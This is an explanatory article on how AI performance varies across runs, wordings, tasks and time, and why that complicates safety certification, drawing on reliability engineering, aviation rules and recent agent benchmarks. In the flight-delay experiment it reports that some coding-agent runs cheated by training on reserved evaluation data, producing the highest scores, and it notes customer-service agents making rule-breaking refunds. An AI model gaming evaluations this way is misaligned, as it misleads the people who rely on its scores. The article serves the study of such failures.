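# How much AI performance varies across tasks and over time, and why that makes safety certification hard

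## What reliability, variance and certification mean

Reliability is the engineering term for how well a system works without failing over a stated time and in stated conditions. Engineers have worked with it for decades in telephone networks, aircraft and nuclear reactors. Artificial intelligence systems mostly come with a different measure, an average score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test questions or tasks). A language model that answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly scores 90%, and people can use that score to rank it against other models. The score is much less useful for deciding whether to let the model set a drug dose or steer a car, because it doesn't show which 100 questions the model got wrong or whether it would get the same ones wrong tomorrow.

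Certification is a formal finding, by a public authority or an accredited body, that a system meets stated safety requirements. For the most serious failures of an aircraft system, the authority wants evidence, specific to one design, that none will occur in the whole service life of the airplane type. AI performance varies from run to run, with the wording of a task, across kinds of task and from month to month. Each kind of variation makes such evidence harder to obtain in a different way.

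### Counting failures

Electropedia, the online vocabulary of the International Electrotechnical Commission (a standards body), defines failure as "loss of ability to perform as required". This definition fits a pump with a broken bearing better than it fits a language model, which can give a wrong dose without having lost any ability and may give the right dose a minute later. *Failure (glossary)* in SEBoK, a reference work for systems engineers, reproduces a definition from the software standards that fits software better. It defines a failure as an event in which a system does not perform a required function within specified limits. Failures defined this way can be counted, whatever their cause.

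A demand is one occasion that calls on the system to do its job, such as a question to a chatbot, a scan to read or a pedestrian to avoid. The failure rate is the expected number of failures per demand, or per hour or mile for a system that works continuously. *Experiences with Software Reliability Measurement* (Bell Labs, 1989) described failures per thousand hours of program execution as a common unit for software.

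Electropedia's *reliability* (2015) gives the standard definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time interval and under given conditions. It adds that the units of the interval (hours, operating cycles, distance) should always be clear. Electropedia measures reliability as a probability, which depends heavily on the length of the interval. If every demand fails independently with probability q, the chance of getting through n demands without a failure is (1 − q)^n. When q is 0.01, a system that "works 99% of the time" is 99% reliable over one demand and about 37% reliable over a hundred.

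### What a reliability claim has to contain

In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) draw the requirements for a reliability claim as a triangle: a definition of failure, a specification of the operating conditions, and documented evidence. If any of the three is missing, other people can't check the claim.

Failure is hard to define for AI because a system can fail without any single component appearing to break. Suppose an assistant for mechanics retrieves an outdated repair procedure, the language model presents it as current, and the mechanic follows it. A definition that covers only the model's answers would miss this failure. Pan and colleagues also count unauthorised actions, privacy breaches and unsafe use of software tools as failures, even when the final answer is right. They count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning is incomplete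 and hands the case to a person. That seems sensible, but the rule needs a limit, because a system that handed over every case would never fail under it and would be useless.

The operating conditions have two parts. An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which the system is designed to work and the rules allow it to, such as certain roads, weather or patients. This corner of the triangle is labelled "operational envelope", which for AI includes the intended users, the expected inputs, the software tools around the model and any attacks it must withstand. An operational profile describes how often each kind of demand occurs in real use. Musa (1999), an engineer who helped develop the idea, illustrated it with a system for handling telephone calls, in which one type of answered voice call made up 18% of operations, a similar unanswered call 17%, and faxes 15%.

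The profile matters because the overall failure rate is an average weighted by it. Suppose that Musa's system failed on one fax in fifty and on one in a thousand of everything else. Its overall failure rate would be 0.15 × 0.02 + 0.85 × 0.001, or about 3.9 failures per thousand demands. If faxes grew from 15% to 40% of traffic, the rate would rise to 8.6 per thousand, even if the code stayed the same. *Application of Software Reliability Modeling to Product Quality and Test Process* (1990) describes a real case at Bell Labs, where engineers compared the reliability they expected of a large industrial system with the results of a beta test (a trial with early users) and attributed the difference to a different operational profile.

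Pan and colleagues want evidence measured on the exact configuration that people will use, both in tests before release and through monitoring afterwards. They consider that evidence valid only while the conditions stay materially the same. If someone changes the model, a tool, a workflow or even one line of the prompt (the text that instructs the model), the affected parts need to be tested again.

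### Four kinds of variation

The simplest kind of variation is between runs of the same task. A language model usually produces text by choosing each successive word fragment at random from a weighted set of possibilities, so the same question can get a right answer now and a wrong one five minutes later. Consistency is the degree to which repeated runs of one task, under the same conditions, give the same outcome. Developers can turn off the random choice, but some variation remains. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, point to rounding in computer arithmetic and to changes in the number of requests a server handles together. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by taking actions, such as issuing a refund.) Older systems such as image classifiers had this problem much less because, as Wang (2025) observes in *Measuring all the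 noises of LLM Evals*, they typically gave their single best prediction.

Performance can also vary between versions of the same task. A customer who writes "end my plan" wants the same thing as one who writes "cancel my subscription", and a database that returns its columns in a different order still holds the same facts. Robustness is how well performance holds up under changes that should matter little or not at all. A system could be perfectly consistent without being robust if it always answered one phrasing correctly and another incorrectly.

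Performance also varies between tasks, or between regimes. A regime is a definable set of conditions or cases within the operational profile, such as night driving or one type of patient. Some variation is expected because some tasks are harder. It becomes a problem when a weak regime is too small to show in the average and the people in it experience the failure repeatedly.

Performance also varies over time, either because the developer updates the system or because the world changes. An update can improve the average and still produce negative flips, cases that the old version got right and the new one gets wrong. Drift is a change in the inputs, or in the relation between inputs and right answers, after the developer built the model. Mishra, Rao and colleagues (2024), in *Reliability, Resilience and Human Factors Engineering for Trustworthy AI Systems*, give the example of a model that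 learned to judge the mood of social media posts and misreads them once slang changes. They describe this as a form of ageing that is fast compared with the wear of a machine. Each new release is supposed to outperform the last, so releases do not quite fit the usual engineering idea of repair, which restores an item to its old condition.

A test that detects one of these kinds can miss the others. For example, running the same question a hundred times in an afternoon measures only consistency.

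### Two systems with the same average

Suppose system A succeeds with probability 0.9 on every task, while system B always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the remaining 10%. Both average 0.9. Rabanser and colleagues make the general point that an accuracy score cannot distinguish failures confined to certain tasks, where a user could expect them, from equally frequent failures that occur at random.

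Repeated attempts can distinguish the two systems. The measure pass^k is the probability that all k attempts at a task succeed. For five independent attempts, system A's pass^k is 0.9^5, or about 0.59. System B succeeds every time on the tasks it can do, so its pass^k stays at 0.90. System A scores higher on the more lenient measure, pass@k, which is the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Over five attempts, pass@k is 0.99999 for A and 0.90 for B.

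An identity from elementary statistics shows what the average does and does not settle. Let p_t be the probability of success on task t, let p be the average of p_t over all tasks, and score each attempt 1 for success and 0 for failure. Then

$$p(1-p) \;=\; \operatorname{mean}_t\big[\,p_t(1-p_t)\,\big] \;+\; \operatorname{Var}_t\big[\,p_t\,\big]$$

The left side is the total variance of the scores. The first term on the right is the variance within tasks, from one attempt to the next. The last term is the variance between tasks, which arises because some tasks are harder than others. Wang calls these two terms prediction variance and data variance. A score of 0 or 1 equals its own square, so the total variance is p − p². The within-task term equals p minus the mean of p_t², and the between-task term equals the mean of p_t² minus p². When they are added, the mean of p_t² cancels, leaving p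 − p².

So an average success rate of 0.9 fixes the total variance at 0.09 but doesn't determine how that variance is split. A third system, C, which always succeeds on half of the tasks and with probability 0.8 on the other half, falls between the first two.

| System | Success probability by task | Average | pass^5 | Variance within tasks | Variance between tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 on all | 0.9 | 0.59 | 0.09 | 0 |
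| B | 1 on 90%, 0 on 10% | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.09 |
| C | 1 on half, 0.8 on half | 0.9 | 0.66 | 0.08 | 0.01 |

Every system with this average has a pass^5 between 0.59 and 0.90. A benchmark that runs each task once cannot show where in that range a system falls, because a single attempt does not show whether a system that failed a task would fail it again.

It is tempting to conclude that B is the better system. That depends on whether someone can recognise the bad tenth in advance. If the failures all fall on, say, handwritten forms, the operator can keep handwritten forms away from B and have a system that never fails on what remains. In the language of the previous pages, the operator narrows the operational design domain. No such restriction helps with A, whose failures can land on any task at all. But A has a remedy that B lacks. Where a checker can tell a right answer from a wrong one,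 and a wrong attempt does no harm, three independent attempts bring A to 99.9%. Retrying leaves B exactly where it was. (A wrong refund or a wrong turn in traffic is harder to retry.)

B loses much of its advantage if nobody can recognise its bad tasks. Its higher pass^5 came from repeating one task. Over five different tasks drawn at random, B succeeds on all five with probability 0.59, the same as A. B is also more exposed to a change in the operational profile. If the bad tasks grow from 10% of demands to 30%, B's success rate drops to 0.7, while A's remains 0.9 under any mix. B also fails on the same cases each time, so a patient of a type it handles badly gets a wrong result at every visit.

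The identity describes one system at one moment, with one wording for each task. Other wordings add another layer of variation, since p_t may itself be an average over phrasings that the system handles well and phrasings it handles badly. An update can also change every p_t without changing p. The identity counts all failures equally, whether the error is a misspelt name or a lethal dose.

### How certification works

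Safety certification starts from that last distinction. The usual process is to identify hazards, assign them to severity classes, set a target failure rate for each class, gather evidence that the system meets those targets, and then approve one fixed configuration. Civil aviation has one of the most explicit versions of this process. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration on the systems of large airplanes, sets out an accepted but not compulsory way to meet the underlying regulation.

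The manufacturer first identifies the ways in which the airplane's functions could fail and classifies them by their effects: no safety effect, minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Catastrophic means multiple fatalities, usually with the loss of the airplane. Every class except "no safety effect" has a maximum probability, which is about a hundred times lower with each step up in severity. A catastrophic failure condition must have an average probability on the order of one in a billion per flight hour, or less. A single airplane would have to fly non-stop for about 114,000 years to log a billion hours.

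The figure came from rough estimates. When British authorities applied a safety standard to Concorde in the 1960s, they estimated the chance of a severe accident at about one in a million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of such accidents came from the design of the airplane's systems. That gave a limit of one in ten million for all systems together. They assumed that an airplane has no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the limit by a hundred, so the target of one in a billion applies to each condition separately. The FAA adopted the approach in 1982.

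Engineers calculate such a number from the known failure rates of components, not by flying for a billion hours. For example, if two independent channels each have a one in 100,000 chance of failing during a flight, both will fail on one flight in ten billion. The FAA also says that no single failure may lead to a catastrophe, however improbable, and it counts multiple failures as one unless the manufacturer can show that they are independent. By that standard, two copies of one AI model that make the same mistake would count as one failure. For complex systems, where exhaustive testing is impossible or impractical, the FAA accepts disciplined development methods as the defence against design errors. Throughout, the probabilities supplement engineering judgement, and a low enough probability is not sufficient on its own.

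Two rules in the guidance bear on averages. If a failure can occur only in one phase of flight, the manufacturer may not average its probability over the whole flight. For example, a failure that is possible only at landing might have a probability of five in a billion on an airplane whose flights last ten hours. Averaged over ten hours, that would be half of one in a billion per hour, comfortably within the target. The FAA has the manufacturer use five in a billion instead, which is outside the target even with the factor of three that the guidance tolerates. The manufacturer should also normally assume with probability 1 that the airplane will meet any discrete condition for which it is designed, such as instrument flight in poor visibility, so it can't treat a failure in fog as less likely because fog is rare. Under rules like these, system B's 90% could not offset the bad tenth, which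 would have to meet the target by itself or fall outside the permitted conditions.

Approval covers an airplane that the manufacturer builds to the approved design and that its owners operate and maintain by approved procedures. If the airplane is modified, someone has to assess how the change affects the existing safety assessment. The result may be as little as a short statement that the old analysis still applies, or as much as a new programme of evidence. A short statement can be enough when engineers can trace which parts the change affects. Retraining a neural network can alter millions of its internal numbers at once, and inspecting them rarely shows which behaviour has changed, so the developer usually has to test the updated model again to find out.

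## Running the same task again

A tester can measure consistency by giving a system the same task several times and counting the successes. Suppose the tester runs every task n times, and one of the tasks succeeds s times. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, give the usual estimators of pass^k and pass@k, which for that one task are:

$$\text{pass}^{\wedge}k=\binom{s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}\qquad\qquad \text{pass@}k=1-\binom{n-s}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

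$\binom{n}{k}$ is the number of ways to pick k of the n runs. So pass^k is the share of those picks in which every run succeeded, and pass@k is the share in which at least one did. A benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

If an evaluation runs each of three tasks four times and k = 2, each task has six possible pairs of runs. If task 2 succeeded on two of its four runs, one pair consists of two successes and one consists of two failures, so the task scores 1/6 on pass^2 and 5/6 on pass@2.

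| Task | Successes in 4 runs | pass@1 | pass@2 | pass^2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |

Squaring the observed success rate is simpler but overestimates pass^2 on average, because it allows the tester to draw the same successful run twice. For task 2, it would give 0.25.

### Sixty thousand attempts at repairing software

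SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 reported problems in real software. An agent tries to fix each problem, and automated tests check the fix. Most researchers run an agent once per task and publish the percentage solved. Bjarnason and colleagues ran the whole benchmark ten times for each of twelve configurations, for a total of 60,000 attempts. The configurations combined three open-weight models (models that anyone can download), two scaffolds and two temperature settings. A scaffold is the program that passes instructions to a model and carries out its actions. Temperature controls the randomness in a model's choice of each token, the word fragment it produces at each step. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most probable token.

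For each configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. If a developer runs the old and new agents once each and reports a three-point improvement, the difference may therefore be only run-to-run variation.

The gap between solving a task once and solving it every time was much larger. The model DeepSWE-preview, in the R2E-Gym scaffold, solved 34.4% of tasks on an average attempt, 52.9% at least once in five attempts, and only 15.5% on all five. The stronger Devstral-2, in the minimal nano-agent scaffold, solved 63.5% on an average attempt, 76.2% at least once in five, and 49.1% on all five.

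We can also use these figures to roughly split the total variance into variance within tasks and variance between tasks. If the outcomes of different tasks are independent, the variance of a single-run score is the within-task variance divided by the number of tasks. DeepSWE-preview's ten scores had a standard deviation of 1.5 points, so its within-task variance was about 0.015² × 500, or 0.11. Its total variance was 0.344 × 0.656, or 0.23. So about half of the variance came from chance differences between attempts at the same task, and half from differences between tasks. For Devstral-2, chance accounted for about a quarter. Both shares are approximate because ten runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation.

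Bjarnason and colleagues found that setting the temperature to 0, the obvious remedy, never reduced the spread between runs and sometimes increased it. At temperature 0 in the R2E-Gym scaffold, Qwen3-32B's scores ranged from 19.8% to 25.2%. The setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average in nano-agent by about a third, from 31.4% to 20.4%, while Devstral-2's average hardly changed.

### Why temperature 0 still varies

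This happens because a computer stores most numbers with a limited number of significant digits and rounds after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the sum. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, because the 0.1 is lost when added to so large a number, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1. In September 2025, the AI company Thinking Machines Lab published *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, an analysis of how this affects language models. The company's engineers summed the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and got 102 different answers.

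Thinking Machines rejected a common explanation for why the order of additions changes between two identical requests to a language model. Many engineers blame parallel computing, because a graphics processor (GPU) works on many parts of a sum at once and the parts may finish in an unpredictable order. But the same matrix multiplication, repeated 1,000 times on one GPU, gave results identical to the last bit, and generating text rarely involves any operation whose order depends on which part finishes first.

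The order depends on how many requests the server processes together. To keep the processor busy, a server groups requests from many users into a batch, and the software divides up its sums differently for small and large batches. Batch size depends on how many other people are using the service, which a user cannot see or control. The rounding can therefore differ slightly when a user sends the same question twice.

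Nearly all of these differences are too small to affect the output, but when two candidate tokens are almost tied, a tiny change can switch which one ranks first. The model uses its own output as input for the next step, so everything after the changed token builds on a different text. Thinking Machines asked a large Qwen model to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City".

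*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) describes rounding differences as an especially severe problem in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of steps before they answer, because a rounding difference in an early token can lead to a different chain and a different result. In agents, a changed token can also change a command, and the reply to that command is then added to the text the model reads. Bjarnason and colleagues found that two attempts at the same repair often diverged within the first few per cent of their tokens and then followed different strategies.

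Thinking Machines rewrote the relevant operations so that they add in the same order whatever the batch size. All 1,000 answers about Feynman then came out identical, but the model ran more slowly. On one GPU, a smaller model took 26 seconds to produce 1,000 short answers with the standard software, 55 seconds with the first repeatable version, and 42 seconds after the engineers improved one component. They attributed much of the slowdown to unoptimised software, so later versions may be faster.

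Even this remedy works only for one version of the hardware and software. Changing the type or number of GPUs can alter the answers again, and an agent still depends on web pages and tools that change on their own. Repeatability lets a tester reproduce a failure and study it, but it doesn't make failures rarer. System A from the earlier comparison succeeds nine times in ten on every task. If it were made repeatable, it would get each exact input either always right or always wrong, much like system B, and its average could stay at 0.9.

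### One task, fifty-two times

A pass rate over hundreds of tasks is a poor measure of how much attempts at a single task vary in quality. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, studied one task in depth. They gave coding agents a working program that predicts whether a US airline flight will leave at least 15 minutes late, and asked them to improve it. They scored each result on a million flights that no agent had seen. The score, AUC, is the probability that the program ranks a late flight above a punctual one, so random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect program scores 1. The original program scored 0.7148.

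In the central experiment, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka paired three agents with two open-weight models and ran each of the six pairings 52 times with the same data, prompt, computing budget and type of machine. Scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107, larger than the 0.0095 gap between the averages of the best and worst pairings. When they simulated the usual practice of comparing a few runs, with three of each pairing, the weaker pairing came out ahead 28% to 44% of the time. They estimated that it would take 39 to 113 runs of each to tell the agents apart reliably. Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. For the software benchmark, Bjarnason and colleagues estimate that detecting a gain of two points takes about nine runs and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36.

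Very little of this variation came from the scoring. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka re-ran finished programs from scratch, the new scores were within about 0.0002 of the originals. But they couldn't hold everything else constant, because they used the models through commercial services whose load and software may have changed during the experiment. A company that buys access to a model can't control these either.

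They then repeated the experiment with a larger model from the same family as one of the original two. Its average score was 0.0091 higher, which is less than the standard deviation between runs. A buyer who tried each model once would have preferred the smaller one 28% of the time.

The most worrying behaviour appeared in only ten of the 312 runs. In those runs, the agent's program broke the rules on data, either by training on examples reserved for evaluation or by computing statistics from the batch of flights it was supposed to predict. The ten runs included the seven highest scores, and without all ten, the best score fell from 0.8293 to 0.7695. At that rate, a tester who makes three runs will see no violation about nine times out of ten. A tester who does get a violation, and looks only at the scores, will probably choose that run as the best.

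Repeating the task helped more with choosing a program than with ranking the agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka discarded the programs that broke the rules and kept the best of three attempts, which raised the typical score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to the larger model. This works because the task has a reliable way to compare finished programs. Taking a vote across repeated runs also makes use of variation, but it has its own requirements.

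### Twenty-four months of agents

Rabanser and colleagues asked whether newer models are also more reliable. They drew on practice in fields such as aviation and nuclear power to divide reliability into consistency, robustness, predictability and safety, and defined twelve measures across these four dimensions. Predictability is how well an agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how often it breaks a rule and how much harm follows.

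Their measure of outcome consistency is

$$C_{\text{out}}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left(2\hat p_t-1\right)^2$$

where T is the number of tasks and p̂_t is the share of runs that succeeded on task t. A task that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and a task that succeeds half the time scores 0. Multiplying out the square gives 1 − 4p̂_t(1 − p̂_t), so C_out is 1 minus four times the within-task variance. System A would score 0.64 and system B would score 1. With only a few runs the measure is flattering, because a task that really succeeds 90% of the time often succeeds on all of them. Over five runs, A would score about 0.71 on average.

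Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. They used 165 questions from GAIA, which require web browsing, work with files and several steps of reasoning. The second benchmark, τ-bench, simulates customer service at an airline, where the agent changes bookings and issues refunds. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of its 50 airline tasks, so the team used only the other 26. Each agent attempted each task five times, at temperature 0 where the model offered that setting. The team also had a language model rewrite every task in five ways, imitating the typos, abbreviations and fragments of real users. They made tools fail at random, changed data formats, and asked each agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100 after every task.

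Their main finding is that overall reliability improved only a little over 24 months while accuracy climbed steadily. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA. Outcome consistency stayed low for all the models. An earlier preprint gave a range of 30% to 75%, which AI as Normal Technology's *New Paper* repeated, but readers later found a mistake in the calculation, so that range is best ignored. Agents tended to choose the same kinds of action on each run but in a different order, and the amount of computing they used for the same task varied widely, especially on GAIA.

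Most agents coped well when a tool timed out or database fields were renamed. Surprisingly, rewording the request caused more trouble. Most of the leading models handled rewording well on τ-bench, but several lost a good deal of accuracy on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that the airline system in τ-bench allows few valid actions, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas on the open web it can lead the agent to run an entirely different search.

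Newer models, Anthropic's in particular, were better calibrated, meaning that their stated confidence more closely matched how often they succeeded, though overconfidence was still severe on τ-bench. Discrimination, the ability to give higher confidence to tasks that succeeded than to those that failed, generally rose on τ-bench, but on GAIA it stagnated, and in some recent models it fell. An agent that succeeds on 70% of tasks and reports 70% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help the user decide which results to check. Even on τ-bench, keeping only the results in which the agent was most confident was no better for most models than keeping results at random. The exceptions were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7, which did modestly better.

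Safety improved in the newest leading models, which broke fewer rules. Most violations were of low or moderate severity, and wrong charges and refunds were the most common kind. Another language model judged the violations, which adds some error. Rabanser and colleagues kept safety out of the overall score because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe in the remaining 1%.

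### How far the finding holds

The headline result rests on a small sample. The τ-bench portion has only 26 airline conversations, so a single task changes accuracy by almost four percentage points, and those conversations cover little of what people ask agents to do. Rabanser and colleagues also used only one scaffold per benchmark, and they acknowledge that a study with different scaffolds could find quite different reliability for the same models. Bjarnason and colleagues, for example, found that Devstral-2 solved 63.5% of tasks in nano-agent and 34.9% in R2E-Gym.

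The choice of measures also makes progress look slower. The overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness, and robustness is itself an average of three measures. Two of those, for failing tools and changed formats, were already near their maximum for most models, so about two-ninths of the overall score had almost no room to rise. The low outcome consistency doesn't depend on this averaging, so it seems the more trustworthy result.

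C_out also needs careful interpretation because it rewards consistent failure as much as consistent success. A model that solves 10% of tasks cannot score below 0.64, while a model that solves half of them can score 0. Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, and suggested that this is because larger models have more ways to approach a problem. Some of the smaller models' consistency may come from failing the same tasks every time. Pass^k gives no credit for consistent failure. In the software experiment, it favoured the stronger agent, Devstral-2, whose pass^5 was 77% of its pass@1, compared with 45% for DeepSWE-preview.

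Princeton University's *Key Findings*, on the team's public dashboard, repeats the conclusion about 24 months of development without naming any newer model. The same group has paused adding new models to *HAL*, its wider leaderboard of agents, according to a notice there. The evidence therefore doesn't cover models released since May 2026.

A more basic objection is that reliability needs no separate work, because a capable enough model will be reliable anyway. A model that is always right is also perfectly consistent, and it can correctly report full confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection for a model with perfect accuracy, but they reply that current models are far from that on realistic tasks and that researchers will keep building harder benchmarks. Until models reach perfect accuracy, accuracy alone cannot distinguish a system like A from one like B.

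The reply's point about harder benchmarks is weak. A company that wants an agent to process refunds cares about refunds, and accuracy on that task might approach 100% however hard the newest benchmark is. High accuracy also forces high consistency, since an average success rate of 99.9% means pass^5 is at least 99.5%. Whether that is enough depends on the use. It surely is for drafting emails, so the objection succeeds there. But a system that handles a million requests a year would still fail a thousand times, and the distribution and severity of those failures would matter as much as before. That failure rate is also far above an airline regulator's target of one in a billion.

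Consistency is not always desirable. A person who uses a model to brainstorm wants different ideas each time, and Rabanser and colleagues would let such users leave out the consistency measure. They also argue that agents need to be more reliable the more independently they act. A coding assistant that fails unpredictably on a tenth of its tasks can still be useful if a programmer reviews its work, but when an agent acts without review, no one catches those failures before they take effect.

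### Tasks outside the test

Repeating a task gives a better estimate of the success rate on that task. It cannot tell the tester how the system would do on a different one. Suppose the N tasks in a test are a random sample from real use, and the tester runs each of them K times. The variance of the measured average is then

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{V_{\text{between}}}{N}+\frac{V_{\text{within}}}{NK}$$

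where the two V terms are the variances between and within tasks. More runs shrink only the second term. For DeepSWE-preview on 500 tasks, the first term alone leaves a standard error of about 1.5 points however often the tester repeats the benchmark. With 26 tasks and a system that always succeeds on 80% of real demands and always fails on the rest, the standard error is about 8 points, and a thousand runs of each task would not reduce it at all.

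The formula also assumes that the tasks resemble real use, which is hard to ensure for an agent. Rabanser and colleagues point out that a general agent may meet web pages, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it, so there is no fixed operational profile to sample from. They present their measures as a practical starting point, not as an estimate of reliability in the engineering sense.

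The flight experiment had this problem despite its unusually large test. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored every program on a million flights from 2006, the same year as the data that the agents used to check their improvements. When they scored the same programs on a million flights from 2007, only a third of the improvement over the original program remained. More runs on the 2006 flights would have measured the original gain more precisely, but they would not have shown that most of it would disappear on the 2007 flights.

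## Changing the wording or details of a task

Each benchmark task is one version of something that people could ask in many ways. A tester can write other versions that have the same answer or need the same method, and check whether the system still gets them right. They might differ in wording, layout, names and numbers, or the objects in a picture. This measures robustness, which repeated runs of a single version cannot measure.

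### Early experiments and a dispute over scoring

Some of the early experiments made only small changes to prompts. Sclar and colleagues (2023) developed FormatSpread, which varies only the separators, capital letters and spacing in a prompt and reports the gap between the best and worst scores. Rewording a prompt can also have a large effect. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026), which reviews FormatSpread, also covers an experiment in which the model Llama-2-70B-chat scored about 55% on the best wordings and 9% on the worst.

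The range between the best and worst scores can only widen as a tester tries more wordings, so it is hard to compare across studies, and most users will get something in between. But a developer can't simply warn users away from the bad wordings, because it is often hard to predict which ones they are, as *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (2026) notes in its review.

Mirzadeh and colleagues (2024) built a benchmark, GSM-Symbolic, by turning school maths problems into templates and filling these with new names and numbers. Models scored lower when only the numbers changed, even though the method of solution was the same. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that on MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, 28 of 34 models did worse on reworded questions than on the originals, and only one did better. One possible explanation for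 both results is that the published questions were in the models' training data.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) argued in *Flaw or Artifact?* that much of the reported sensitivity comes from how answers are marked. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Some testers use a program that looks for an exact answer, so it can mark "the second option" wrong when the key has "B". Others don't let the model write an answer and compare the probabilities it gives to a set of listed answers. Either method can miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Hua and colleagues concluded that modern models are less sensitive to changes of template than researchers had believed.

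Marking errors probably explain a good part of the older results, but not all of them. The answer to a school maths problem is a number, so a correct answer is unlikely to be marked wrong because of its wording. Several of the leading agents that Rabanser and colleagues tested also lost accuracy on GAIA when the requests imitated the loose phrasing of real users.

### Humanity's First Exam

On 24 November 2026, Google DeepMind released a benchmark that combines altered tasks with repeated runs. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) describes 544 elementary prompts that cover 20 basic skills. In one, the model sees a picture of coffee mugs and has to count those in the foreground with no steam rising from them. In another, it has to list the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The name plays on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge.

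The prompts form 136 families of four. Each family has a seed question and three variations that change the wording, objects or layout but keep the underlying logic (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*). The team ran each prompt six times, without web search or code.

The main measure is family pass^4, the probability that a model gets all 16 answers right in four attempts at each of the four prompts. If the attempts are independent and the model's success probabilities on the four prompts are p₁ to p₄, then for one family

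$$\text{family pass}^{\wedge}4=(p_1\,p_2\,p_3\,p_4)^4$$

and the benchmark score is the average over families. This is a strict standard. A model that got every prompt right 99% of the time would score only 0.99^16, or about 85%. If a model always solved three prompts in a family and never the fourth, it would score 75% on average accuracy and zero on family pass^4.

The five best models got 96% to 98% of answers right on a single attempt and solved every family at least once, but their family pass^4 averaged 85.8%. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4%, while Google's flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon, scored 80.5% and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 73.7%. The weakest of the 18 models scored 18.6%. Kelly and colleagues call the difference between solving a family at least once and solving all of it every time the Family Reliability Gap. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

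### What produces the gap

Astra's errors were concentrated in a few families. It got 97.8% of answers right on a single attempt. If the errors had fallen at random across all the prompts, it would have got all 16 answers right in 0.978^16, or 70%, of families. It actually did so in 92.4%. Astra is therefore more like system B from the earlier comparison, which always failed on the same tenth of its tasks, than like system A, which could fail on any task. An operator could use this pattern if the weak families had something recognisable in common.

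Kelly and colleagues attribute 73% of the models' wrong answers to visual perception. Rojas (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* that 31% of wrong answers involved a misjudged position, direction or path, and 23% a miscount of objects. Of the 544 prompts, 316 (58%) include pictures. If perception errors occur only on prompts with pictures, those prompts produced wrong answers at least 1.9 times as often as prompts without them.

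Giving the models more time to reason helped much less with visual perception than with mathematical and other text tasks. This is probably because a model can catch an arithmetic mistake by rechecking its steps, but if it has misread the picture, every later step relies on the wrong facts. The exam suggests that current models handle altered text, including altered numbers, better than altered pictures, although it does not replicate GSM-Symbolic.

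Family pass^4 doesn't separate failures of consistency from failures of robustness. One family might score zero because the model always fails on one variation. Another might score low because the model gets each of the four prompts wrong a third of the time, at random. Taking a majority vote over several runs could help with the random errors, but not with the variation the model always fails on. Kelly and colleagues also measure pass^4 on single prompts, and comparing the two scores helps tell these cases apart.

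Solving a family at least once is also weak evidence of ability. Suppose a model can't count the mugs without steam but can tell that there are three, four or five. If it picks one of those numbers at random each time, it has an 80% chance of being right at least once in four attempts. Some of the gap may therefore reflect a missing skill hidden by lucky guesses.

### How Google chose the questions

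The team used social media posts that showed leading models making elementary mistakes to work out which basic skills to test, then wrote new seed questions. Five models attempted each seed four times, and the team kept it only if at least one attempt failed. A seed also had to be simple to explain and easy for people without special knowledge, and failing it had to look absurd for a leading model. In all, 321 seeds met these criteria, and the final exam has 136 families.

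The exam therefore over-represents questions that models get wrong. Astra failed to complete 7.6% of families, but its failure rate on easy questions in general is presumably much lower.

The selection also makes claims about progress harder to judge. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports "significant progress" by leading models over the previous six months but gives no figures. The team filtered the seeds in May and June 2026 against the models then available, so the exam is full of questions those models did badly on. A later model with different weaknesses would tend to score higher even if it were no more robust overall. The progress may well be real, but a fairer test would use new questions that weren't selected for being hard for the older models.

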